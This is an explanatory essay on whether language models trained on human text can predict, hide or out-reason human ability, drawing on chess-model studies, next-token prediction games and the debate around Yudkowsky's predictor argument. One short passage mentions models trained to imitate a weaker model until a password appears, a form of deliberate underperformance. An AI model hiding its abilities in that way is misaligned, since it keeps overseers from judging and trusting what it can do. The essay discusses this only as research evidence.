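# Do networks trained on human text think better than the people who wrote it?

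## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word. Because people wrote that text, one might expect the network to become, at best, a very good copy of them.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that a model trained only to imitate its data has no obvious reason to outperform the people who produced that data at what they were trying to do. They then trained a network only on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the training data.

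How far this can go is in dispute. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, holds that a predictor need not stop at the level of the writers it predicts. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think that imitation on its own probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Some of the dispute comes from loose wording, because "thinks better than people" can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own kind of test:

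- The *prediction claim*: networks predict human text better than people can. To test it, give people and a network the same passage, hide the next word and score the guesses.
- The *hidden ability claim*: networks hold knowledge or skill that their ordinary outputs do not show. Here the outputs alone won't do, and researchers need some way to read or alter what goes on inside.
- The *superior reasoning claim*: the mechanisms inside networks reason better than human minds do, in some domain or in general. A test needs hard problems with checkable answers, and also some evidence of how the network got there, since a right answer can come from memory.

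### Why one version can hold without the others

The prediction claim is the easiest to support. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that people were worse at guessing the next piece of text on a web page than even small, early models such as GPT-2-large, which was not considered a strong reasoner. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a good predictor may still plan badly, and that a model may outpredict people because it stores more general knowledge than a person does. Someone who remembers more surnames and stock phrases will guess more words correctly without thinking any better.

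Chess engines reason better than people about chess without predicting their moves well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often engines picked the move that a human player actually made. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at the time, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and the best version of Leela, which learned by playing itself, matched 46%. Maia, a network with a similar design to Leela's that learned from human games, matched more than 52%. Letting Maia search ahead, which is a large part of what makes engines strong, lowered its score by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, Maia-3, matched 57.1% on a different test set. The 2020 comparison didn't measure how well people predict the moves, so it isn't an exact test of the prediction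 claim in chess, but it does show that outplaying people and predicting them are separate skills.

The hidden ability claim can be true of a model even if the other two claims, about prediction and reasoning, are false. Developers have trained models to imitate a weaker model until a password appears in the input. A model that is poor at both prediction and reasoning could be trained the same way, and it would then have more ability than it showed.

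### How a language model arrives at a word

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science. For a long time models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters.

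The network first replaces each token with a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of *layers*, from a dozen to more than a hundred. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from other tokens, a second step transforms each token's list separately, and the layer adds the results to the list. A token's *hidden state* is its list after a given layer. "Bank" starts with the same numbers in every sentence, but a few layers later its hidden state depends on whether "river" or "deposited" came before it.

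The network uses the last hidden state to compute a *logit*, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. One run from input to probabilities is called a *forward pass*. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so every new token requires another pass.

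*Temperature* controls how randomly the next token is picked. If z is a token's logit and T the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Changing the temperature can greatly change the quality of the output, even though it changes nothing inside the network.

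A model has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has the same depth whether the next word is easy to predict or is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. The model can work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps (*written reasoning*, or chain of thought), because each token it writes adds another pass and later passes can use that token.

### Loss and perplexity

The training score is the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits, because 0.25 is one half multiplied by itself. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, so here it is 4, which matches the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 (1 bit) and 0.125 (3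 bits) also give an average loss of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. Lower is better for both measures.

Another measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor's top choice was right. In people, accuracy is far easier to measure than a probability-based score, because they can name a likely next word but can't write down 50,000 probabilities.

The loss can't reach zero, because some text is unpredictable. If a text records fair coin flips, for example, any predictor's average loss is at least 1 bit per flip. The loss is lowest when a model's predictions match what people write, including their mistakes. If 60% of writers make the same factual error in a given context, the model with the lowest expected loss gives that error a 60% probability. That model will usually output the wrong answer. It may also have learned the right answer, which it gives a lower probability, and how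 to distinguish the writers who know it from those who don't.

### Base models and what further training does to them

A *base model* has had only the training described so far, and hardly anyone uses one. The assistants that people use have been trained further, partly through *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever led to high-scoring outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems.

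The further training makes models worse at predicting people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured the probability that different models gave to each participant's actual responses. Base models predicted these better than their further-trained versions in almost every pairing. The effects are small, averaging 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason and 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions, but they are larger in newer models. In the Qwen family of open models, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving as predictors. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning,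 Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human shortcuts and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites. The same pattern seems to hold for opinions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work by Suh and others in which base models predicted people's opinions far better than further-trained ones did.

So researchers have to specify which model they tested. The prediction claim applies most directly to base models. A brilliant proof from a model trained with reinforcement learning may support the superior reasoning claim, but it doesn't show how much of the ability came from human text. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

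### Reading and changing hidden states

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes the goal of training from the mechanism that training produces. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people do sums without thinking about reproduction. He points to work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the hidden ability and superior reasoning claims by calling the model "just a next-token predictor", with nothing else inside to look for. It shows that the mechanisms can be strange, but gives no reason to think they are better than ours.

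Researchers often test what information a network holds by using a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one fact from hidden states. They gather many inputs with known labels, such as chess positions in which a queen is or isn't under threat, and record the hidden state for each. Then they fit a weight to every number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum separates the positions with a threatened queen from the rest. If the probe also works on new positions, the hidden states contain the fact in a readable form, though the network may not use it.

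An *intervention* tests whether a network uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers change the hidden state partway through a forward pass, run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Maia-2, a network that is given a chess position and the players' ratings and predicts the move someone of that strength would make, including blunders. They gathered more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Only the rating changes, while the board and the network's weights stay the same. Probes for 172 chess concepts suggest that the network still registers the threat when set to play like a beginner. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across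 the eleven rating settings.

Jiao and colleagues then amplified *features*, directions in the hidden states that stand for something, choosing ones tied to the concept overlooked in the weak move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of features. They also retrained only the final layer, which turns hidden states into logits for moves, and left the hidden states unchanged. This raised the share to 82.8%.

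The new layer had little capacity to learn chess of its own, because it only takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Most of the gain also remained when the layer trained only on hidden states from the highest rating setting.

This is good evidence for a mild form of the hidden ability claim. It is mild because Maia-2 already plays the recovered moves when someone enters a higher rating. A stronger form would need skill that no ordinary input brings out. The result also has no bearing on superior reasoning, because the top setting starts at a rating of 2000, which plenty of people reach.

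### Better than whom, and at what

"Outstrips human cognition" is vague about the humans. A network might beat the average writer in its training data, or the best one, or all of them working together. Zhang and colleagues set the bar at the best single source. In their definition a model *transcends* its sources if its average score on a test is higher than the highest average score of any one of them:

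R(model) > max R(source i)

This standard is easier to meet than it looks, because a model can meet it without beating any expert at their own subject. If the test covers law and cryptography, a model that only equals the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on cryptography will beat both of them overall. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. It works as long as people write mostly about what they know.

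A second route is averaging. Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional facts, gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about it, and trained GPT-2 on text expressing those beliefs. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were random, so the right answer appeared more often than any particular wrong one, and picking the most probable token amounted to taking a vote. This depended on a low temperature; at a temperature of 1, the accuracy of such models stayed near that of a single expert. Real people often share the same misconception, in which case the vote produces the wrong answer.

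The third route is combining what different people know. One expert knows that A leads to B, another knows that B leads to C, and the test asks what A ultimately leads to. The two experts would have to talk to each other to answer it. So none of the three routes takes a model beyond what the people who wrote its training text could work out by pooling their knowledge. To go beyond that, the model would have to produce something the whole group would miss, and whether it had done so would depend on how much time and equipment the group had.

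The answer also depends on which skills we count. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to putting people and machines on one scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to reach goals in environments. There are many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score depends on a choice of weights, and another choice that is about as reasonable would give a very different score. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI can be superhuman at one task and fail at the next in a way that few people would. They also distinguish *outward* familiarity, acting as people do, from *inward* familiarity, doing so by the same mechanisms. A network that writes just like a person may have only outward familiarity.

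They therefore argue that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high IQ score doesn't establish broad ability either. Such scores may go along with other capacities in people, but that doesn't mean they do in other systems.

Researchers can still compare people and networks within a domain, but the general claim that networks reason better is harder to defend. The ranking would be the same however the tasks were weighted only if a network beat people at every task anyone wanted to include. Otherwise, the claim has to be limited to a specific domain.

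## The argument that predicting people is harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023, the month after OpenAI released GPT-4, one of its GPT language models. He wanted to rebut the idea that a model can't become smarter than the people whose writing it learns from. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One reader commented that even skilled engineers at Google would say a network can't exceed human level because the internet itself is at human level.

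Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks this job can require more intelligence than even the smartest of the writers had, because predicting what someone will write is a different task from writing it.

### Why the predictor can have the harder job

A writer often knows something that the predictor has to work out. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Suppose one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but the predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it. If it can't, and spreads its guess evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on "89" is about 4.4 bits. If it can, the loss is close to zero, so training rewards a skill that the writer didn't need. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to manage this with large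 primes; he only wants to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

He makes the same point with hashes. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string, and a good one is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. A person can write a hash followed by the original text by starting with the text and computing its hash. A predictor reading from left to right sees the hash first, so it has to work out the text from the hash. Tom Shlomi, a commenter, added that ordinary writing often gives an outcome before the events that led to it, as when a chess record names the winner above the moves.

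A lot of writing also reports facts that nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A model is given a report of a patient who becomes confused and develops tremors, up to just before the result of an ammonia test. The doctor only had to write down the measurement, but the model has to guess it. The model gives "elevated" 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". Its loss on that word is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated". Training then adjusts every parameter slightly to make "normal" more likely, and over many reports the model learns some medicine.

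The results section of a scientific paper works the same way. Yudkowsky borrows an image from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described text as the shadow of the processes in the world that caused it. To predict text well, a model has to learn something about those processes. How much it can learn depends on how much information the earlier text contains about what follows. A medical test result, for example, may be almost as hard to predict as a coin flip, even from everything the doctor wrote before it.

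The model also has less time than the writer. A person can spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, but GPT-4 has to predict each word in one forward pass, through what Yudkowsky loosely puts at 200 layers. This comparison overstates the model's disadvantage a little, because at every word the model can read all the earlier ones, which already contain much of the hour's work. The hard tokens are those where the result of unseen work first appears, such as the last figure of a long calculation. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a detailed reply, also pointed out that people do improvise rap battles.

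A predictor also has to foresee people's mistakes. Suppose a schoolchild always forgets to carry, so she writes 62 when asked for 17 × 6. A teacher who knows her habit will predict 62 while knowing that the answer is 102. In Yudkowsky's version, an actress knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make, and she makes them when she plays you. Her performance is no evidence that she is as error-prone as you are.

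This part of the argument bears on the claim of hidden ability, but it shows only that such ability is possible, since a model that had learned nothing except the child's faulty method would also write 62.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who, without effort, makes up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky then imagines a mind, well beyond GPT-4, that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading the speaker's whole social media history, and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next.

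He ends with two stronger conclusions. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. He also thinks it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do, because the task is both different and harder. Most of the criticism concerns these conclusions. Hardly anyone in the discussion argued that GPTs are limited to human-level ability.

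### Words as the surface of thought

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had used the gap between thoughts and words to argue almost the opposite. In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he wrote that words only trace our real thoughts, and that most of what goes on in a person's head is never written down, so no dataset contains it. He concluded that training on human words alone would probably never produce a powerful system. The one exception he allowed was a system already powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but he added that by then it would no longer really be imitating them. In the next item, he guessed that whatever is inside GPT-3 is very alien, and would translate poorly into human thought even if we could read its numbers.

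The 2022 and 2023 arguments are compatible. If the text leaves out most of the thinking, a model must either reconstruct some of it or stop improving. In 2022 Yudkowsky mostly expected models to stop improving. He has since said that GPT-4 got further than he had expected networks to get just by adding layers.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also written for the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the actress. She now has to learn each individual drunk in a particular bar. She might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she wouldn't get drunk. If she did, she would start confusing one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse, so anyone adjusting her brain to make her predictions better would undo the change. In the same way, they argue, training on reports of psychedelic trips shouldn't produce a network whose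 own processing resembles a trip.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the possible objection that a human actress draws on her own feelings to play a role, and they think it helps their case. People can imagine being Alice because they have the same kind of brain and can use it as a template. A network begins training without such a template, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find some other way to predict her anger.

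Their argument is strongest against the idea that the whole network takes on the state of whoever it is predicting. It is weaker against the possibility that part of the network runs a process much like Alice's, because the actress story allows for such parts.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* gives an example from programming rather than acting. A programmer can read a few lines of Python and predict what they will print. The computer gets the output by translating the lines into machine instructions and executing them one at a time, which the programmer doesn't do. So predicting a process doesn't require working the way it does. The example doesn't settle whether a given network predicts human text by thinking as people do or in some other way.

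### What "impedance mismatch" could mean here

Engineers have a name for the trouble that arises when two well-made things fit together badly. Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current, measured in ohms. Where a signal passes from a cable with impedance A into a device with impedance B, part of it bounces back, and for simple resistances the share of the power lost this way is

((B − A) / (B + A))²

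A 300-ohm antenna on a 50-ohm cable reflects about half the power back, even though both parts work properly. A 50-ohm antenna would reflect none.

Programmers borrowed the phrase for databases. A program may represent a customer as an object that points to her orders, each of which points to products. A relational database holds the same facts as rows in separate tables, linked by matching values such as customer numbers. Saving the customer's data means flattening the objects into rows, and loading it means rebuilding them. Both designs work well on their own, but translating between them takes effort and is a common source of bugs.

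Applied to networks and people, the phrase is an analogy, and it can support quite different conclusions.

One reading is that a network needs surplus ability to match people. A computer that runs old console games by emulating the console's chip usually has to be much faster than the console, because it takes many steps to reproduce each of the chip's steps. If a network has to emulate a foreign kind of mind, then a network that performs as well as a person must have more capacity than its performance shows. But more capacity isn't the same as better reasoning. A fast computer emulating a 1985 chess program makes the same moves the program made then. For this reading to support the claim that networks reason better than the people who wrote their training text, the network would also have to use some of its capacity to think about the subject in its own way.

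Another reading is that human text is a poor channel for what networks compute, so their outputs show only part of it. This is appealing because choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 16.6 bits, while a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64,000 bits. Almost all of the hidden state never appears in the next token, although much of it may be redundant or useless.

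*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) develops a similar idea called "representation mismatch". It argues that language, logic and mathematical formulas lose part of the world because they divide it into separate symbols, so rules written in those symbols can't fully capture what a model can do. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much ability the rules leave out.

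*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) examined the steps that models write before they answer. Writing these steps made the models more accurate, but the steps depended on one another in ways that differed substantially from what human readers assumed. This is some evidence that readers misunderstand how the text works, though it doesn't show that the model is doing something cleverer than the text suggests.

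The poor-channel reading also applies to people. "AGI Ruin" says that words only trace our thoughts, and if so, our writing understates our thinking too. The reading favours networks only if they lose more than we do when putting thoughts into words, and nobody has shown that they do.

The misfit could also make networks weaker. On this reading, they use enormous resources on things brains do easily. Yudkowsky and Soares mention training on trillions of tokens. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words, several thousand times fewer. Kulveit thought GPT-4 was clearly no better than people at abstracting from examples, since it needed more data to learn a pattern.

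The best reading seems to vary from task to task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that models' abilities have a different "shape" from ours. Models can be erratic on questions that a person would answer consistently. Yet Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt, which might take a person several weeks.

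### Can the two tasks be compared?

Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky that human intelligence is not the upper limit for predicting internet text, but he rejected the claim that the task is harder than being a human. He wrote that part of a brain's work is to reduce errors in predicting what the senses will report, and that without limits on performance, this task is as open-ended as predicting text. He gave the example of a friend who worked on the data analysis behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to model the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions.

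He called the comparison of difficulty a type error, meaning that it compares things of different kinds. "Predict the internet" is a task with no stated standard, while "being a human" describes someone performing at a certain level. Comparing their difficulty requires a standard for both. Predicting the activity of your own retina well enough to get by as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but that comparison holds the first task to an ordinary standard and the second to a nearly perfect one.

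People would fail to match GPT-4's actual performance at its task, and GPT-4 would fail to match ordinary human performance at theirs, so neither is better overall. Kulveit's phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, but nobody concludes from this that it is smarter than he is.

Paul Christiano, who earlier led language model alignment research at OpenAI, similarly thought that getting GPT-4's score on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than getting a human's score on the human task.

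Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only the narrower claim that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. He was opposing the argument that training on human text can't give a model abilities humans lack, because it wouldn't need them to imitate humans. Kulveit agreed that this argument is wrong, but still thought parts of the essay argued badly against it. A later reviewer on the forum LessWrong suspected the essay of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and falls back on a modest one when challenged.

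The modest claim is sound, and a standard formula shows why. A predictor's expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = H + D

H is the unpredictability of the text itself, and D is the penalty for giving the wrong probabilities, which falls to zero only when they match the true ones. Humans are far from matching them, since even small early models beat people at guessing the next token. So a network with exactly human ability would still have a D above zero and could lower its loss by predicting better. Another LessWrong commenter defended the essay on this basis, reading it as a claim about which way training pushes a network once it has reached human level.

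### What training rewards and what it reaches

Rewarding an ability doesn't mean that training will produce it. Kulveit compared this to the lottery. People would gain a great deal from predicting the winning numbers, and some try, but we can infer very little from this about what people can do.

Christiano made the point with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on this game that wins a third of the time has learned nothing beyond guessing. You can't judge how good the program is from how hard it would be to play perfectly.

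Kulveit emphasizes how a system allocates limited resources. Suppose that prime factors make up one token in a billion, and that learning to factor would save 4 bits on each. The average loss would fall by four billionths of a bit. If better use of commas saved a hundredth of a bit on one token in twenty, the gain would be 125,000 times larger, so a network with limited capacity would do better to learn about commas first.

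A commenter named Ward A gave a more everyday example: "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model can name the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much toward the training score.

The same reasoning weakens the actress example. Kulveit divided a person's errors into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to run the process that produced it. To predict the answers of the schoolchild who forgets to carry, the network can multiply the way she does, and it need not also learn the correct method. Random errors are about as predictable as lottery numbers. He thought any mind that could predict "mongo" would be so far beyond superintelligence that our intuitions about it are worthless.

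Still, a large network trained on trillions of tokens can learn many skills that only rarely help it predict text. Pages of sums are far more common than lists of numbers with their prime factors, and a person who writes the right medical term has usually used some medical knowledge to choose it. Researchers have to test a particular network to find out which of these skills it has learned, because they can't tell from the loss function.

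### In order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano accepted much of the essay. He thought it best to regard GPTs as predictors, and expected them to become much smarter than people in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it, a question the loss function does not settle.

Suppose you want a model to predict how a news story will turn out. You could have it predict the outcome directly, or you could have it predict a person reasoning about the story step by step and use that person's conclusion. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead a person to them.

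Christiano expected each method to do better in some ways. The direct method can draw on the model's unspoken knowledge of how news stories go, which no person has to the same degree. But he thought imitating human steps was generally the most useful way to apply models to economically important work. A far better predictor would gain almost nothing from the steps, because it would already have done the thinking needed to predict them. He expected AI to transform the world well before models got that good, so he treated the question as open to experiment.

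If models do best when they write out human-style steps, their success is weak evidence that they reason better than people, even where they beat most people, because they could be applying our methods faster and with more facts. Doing well in a single forward pass, on problems whose answers they can't have memorised, would be better evidence that they have methods of their own.

The study of how people read models' reasoning makes the test harder to interpret. It found that the written steps depend on one another in ways readers don't expect, so a model may write something that looks like human reasoning but use it differently than a person would. Readers therefore can't tell from the text alone whether the model is using a human method.

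### How foreign are these networks?

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejects the premise that networks are alien. In his view, powerful thinking mostly comes from simple learning processes applied to complex data. Brains and language models both learn largely by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct the result. Engineers arrived at this mix mostly by looking for whatever worked, rather than by trying to copy the brain. Given these similarities, and because the training data comes mainly from people, he expects the resulting minds to occupy a small region of the space of possible minds, not far from human ones.

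He also cites a training technique that confines a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers to a region of at most 40 dimensions. He acknowledges that ordinary training is much freer, but he expects its results to fill only a tiny part of the available space too. This is a reason to think that networks resemble one another, but it doesn't show that they resemble people. The argument for that resemblance has to rest on the way of learning and the data that networks and people share.

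Brain recordings offer a more direct comparison. In a typical study, people listen to a story in a scanner while a language model processes the same words. Researchers then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's hidden states, and test it on passages they didn't use for fitting. A commenter on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* listed more than a dozen papers that compare brains with language models, and mentioned unpublished work in which the largest models predicted some brain regions almost as well as the noise in the recordings allows.

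The post's author replied that these results concern the parts of the brain that process language, and that a similar structure needn't do a similar job. That seems fair. A good fit shows that the brain and the network track some of the same things about words, but they could still use that information to solve problems in different ways.

Opinion is still divided on how closely language models' thinking resembles ours. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argues that language models think more like people than we suppose. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also points to striking similarities in how models and people represent and process information. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) finds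 that models increasingly behave like people without necessarily acquiring human-like cognitive structures. It attributes this gap to how models learn, and says that more data or larger models are unlikely to close it.

If Pope is right, the surplus-ability reading of impedance mismatch is much weaker, because a network that already resembles a brain has little to emulate. Networks could still reason better than people, since a mind with human methods, far more knowledge and no fatigue could outreason any of us, while an alien mind could easily be worse. Kulveit's position seems the most sensible, that a network could either think as a person would or predict people in a very inhuman way, depending on its particular limits and design.

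### The view that models level off near human ability

Defenders of the levelling-off view argue that base models get their skills by emulating what people write, so their progress should slow once their answers are about as good as the best human ones. They therefore think base models are an exception to the common argument that human ability is nothing special, so an AI improving quickly towards our level will probably continue past it. Similarly, an image classifier that learns from human labels can become cheaper and more consistent than the people who labelled the pictures, but not vastly better at recognising what is in them.

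This view is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky wrote. Its defenders can grant that prediction is harder than imitation, and that a perfect predictor would need models of people at least as rich as the people themselves, because their claim is about what the model outputs. A base model asked to cure a disease that nobody can cure will continue the text roughly as some person would have. Even if it had worked out a cure, writing it down would be a prediction error. So outputs can level off while internal ability continues to grow, as the hidden ability claim describes.

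A model has plenty of room in a single forward pass to look up stored knowledge and apply shortcuts, but little to follow a long procedure. We shouldn't expect it to find, in one pass, the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit number, even if its training text contained many such divisions.

How strictly the outputs level off depends on what produced the text. Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that models have no such bound, and suggests thinking of the internet as the work of the whole universe, with people as the parts that touch the keyboard. When a text records a measurement, the right continuation depends on nature, so a good enough predictor could give results that no person could have foreseen. The tests on laboratory results and planetary orbits check whether models can do this. The view that outputs level off looks much stronger for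 text that records a person's opinion or plan. And if a prompt describes technology far beyond anything that exists, the most likely continuation is science fiction.

In 2023, a commenter called titotal argued that a GPT trained on human chess games would use its capacity to model how Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, would move, and would lose badly to an engine built to win. Shlomi answered that a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level if the prompt included the winner before the first move. That could work if the model had learned what winning play looks like beyond the level of its examples, but titotal doubted that it could learn this by matching patterns in human games.

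Even defenders of the levelling-off view think further training could take models well past human level. By 2024 developers were using so much of it that one LessWrong reviewer called the limits of pure prediction an academic question, but those limits still matter to anyone who wants to know where a model's ability came from.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that training only on human text is no "fundamental limitation", but that they can't say whether language models trained this way will learn enough to automate science. Yudkowsky's argument proves that training on human text doesn't limit a network to human level, but it doesn't support the claim that networks hide their abilities or reason better than we do. Finding out whether any existing network has surpassed us requires testing one.

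## People against language models at guessing the next word

People and networks can both try to guess the next word of the same text. Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them then at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, compared them this way in 2022 and revised their analysis in 2024. As far as they knew, nobody had yet made a like-for-like comparison between people and modern models on ordinary web text. They built two games from passages in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One game measured accuracy and the other measured perplexity.

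### Naming the likeliest token

In the accuracy game, a player saw part of a random page and typed the token that seemed most likely to come next. The website then showed the real token, and the player guessed the one after it. Sixty people played for $30 an hour. Some were Redwood staff and advisers, and the rest were members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, got 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player.

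The models would have had an unfair advantage if they had memorised the pages during training. To check for this, the researchers compared how well GPT-Neo models did on passages used in their training and on passages held back from the same collection. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1% right on the first kind and 48.3% on the second. The version with 1.3 billion parameters got 54.5% and 54.7%. So memorisation probably explains very little of the gap.

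Other studies that Shlegeris and colleagues cite found similar human scores. In 2022, Goldstein and others reported that a group of 50 people guessed 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 guessed 36%. In a 1997 study, eight people filled in 26% of missing words, even though they could also see the words after the gap.

### Estimating a human perplexity

Language models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens. A person's top guess reveals little about the probabilities they would assign, and people can't list one for every token in a vocabulary, so players of the perplexity game compared two tokens at a time. Each player read up to 120 tokens of a page, then saw the real next token alongside a decoy generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player rated how likely a given one of the two was to be real, choosing from eleven options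 between 1% and 99%. Fifty-four people took part, and those who finished a set of questions made 1,640 comparisons.

Comparisons are enough because probabilities add up to one. If h(y) is the probability that people give to the real token y, and r(x, y) is how likely they think x is relative to y, then

h(y) = 1 / (the sum of r(x, y) over every token x)

If a vocabulary has three words, the real next word is "dog", and people think "cat" is half as likely as "dog" and "fish" a quarter as likely, then they give "dog" a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 57%. Their loss is 0.8 bits.

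With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions for every position in the text. The researchers instead used GPT-2 small to draw a few candidate tokens. It draws likely tokens more often, so they corrected for this by dividing each ratio by the probability of drawing that token. The average of the results estimates the full sum, a method called importance sampling.

Using a model to make the decoys created another problem. A player who thought that GPT-2's guesses looked exactly like real text should answer 50% every time, however unlikely one of the words seemed. The game therefore multiplied each score by the probability, g, that GPT-2 small had given to the token that turned out to be real. The case where x is real and y is the decoy has a probability proportional to h(x)g(y), and its score carries a factor of g(x). In the opposite case the factors are h(y)g(x) and g(y).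 Both cases therefore contain g(x)g(y), which drops out, and a player who answers p for token x has an expected score proportional to

h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)

This is highest when p = h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)), which gives the researchers the ratio they want.

People's estimated perplexity was higher, and so worse, than that of the language models the researchers tested the same way. The size of the gap is unreliable because the questions covered only 120 positions and the method assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind and play perfectly, though some found the scoring hard to understand. Drawing so few decoys also makes any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in the researchers' tests.

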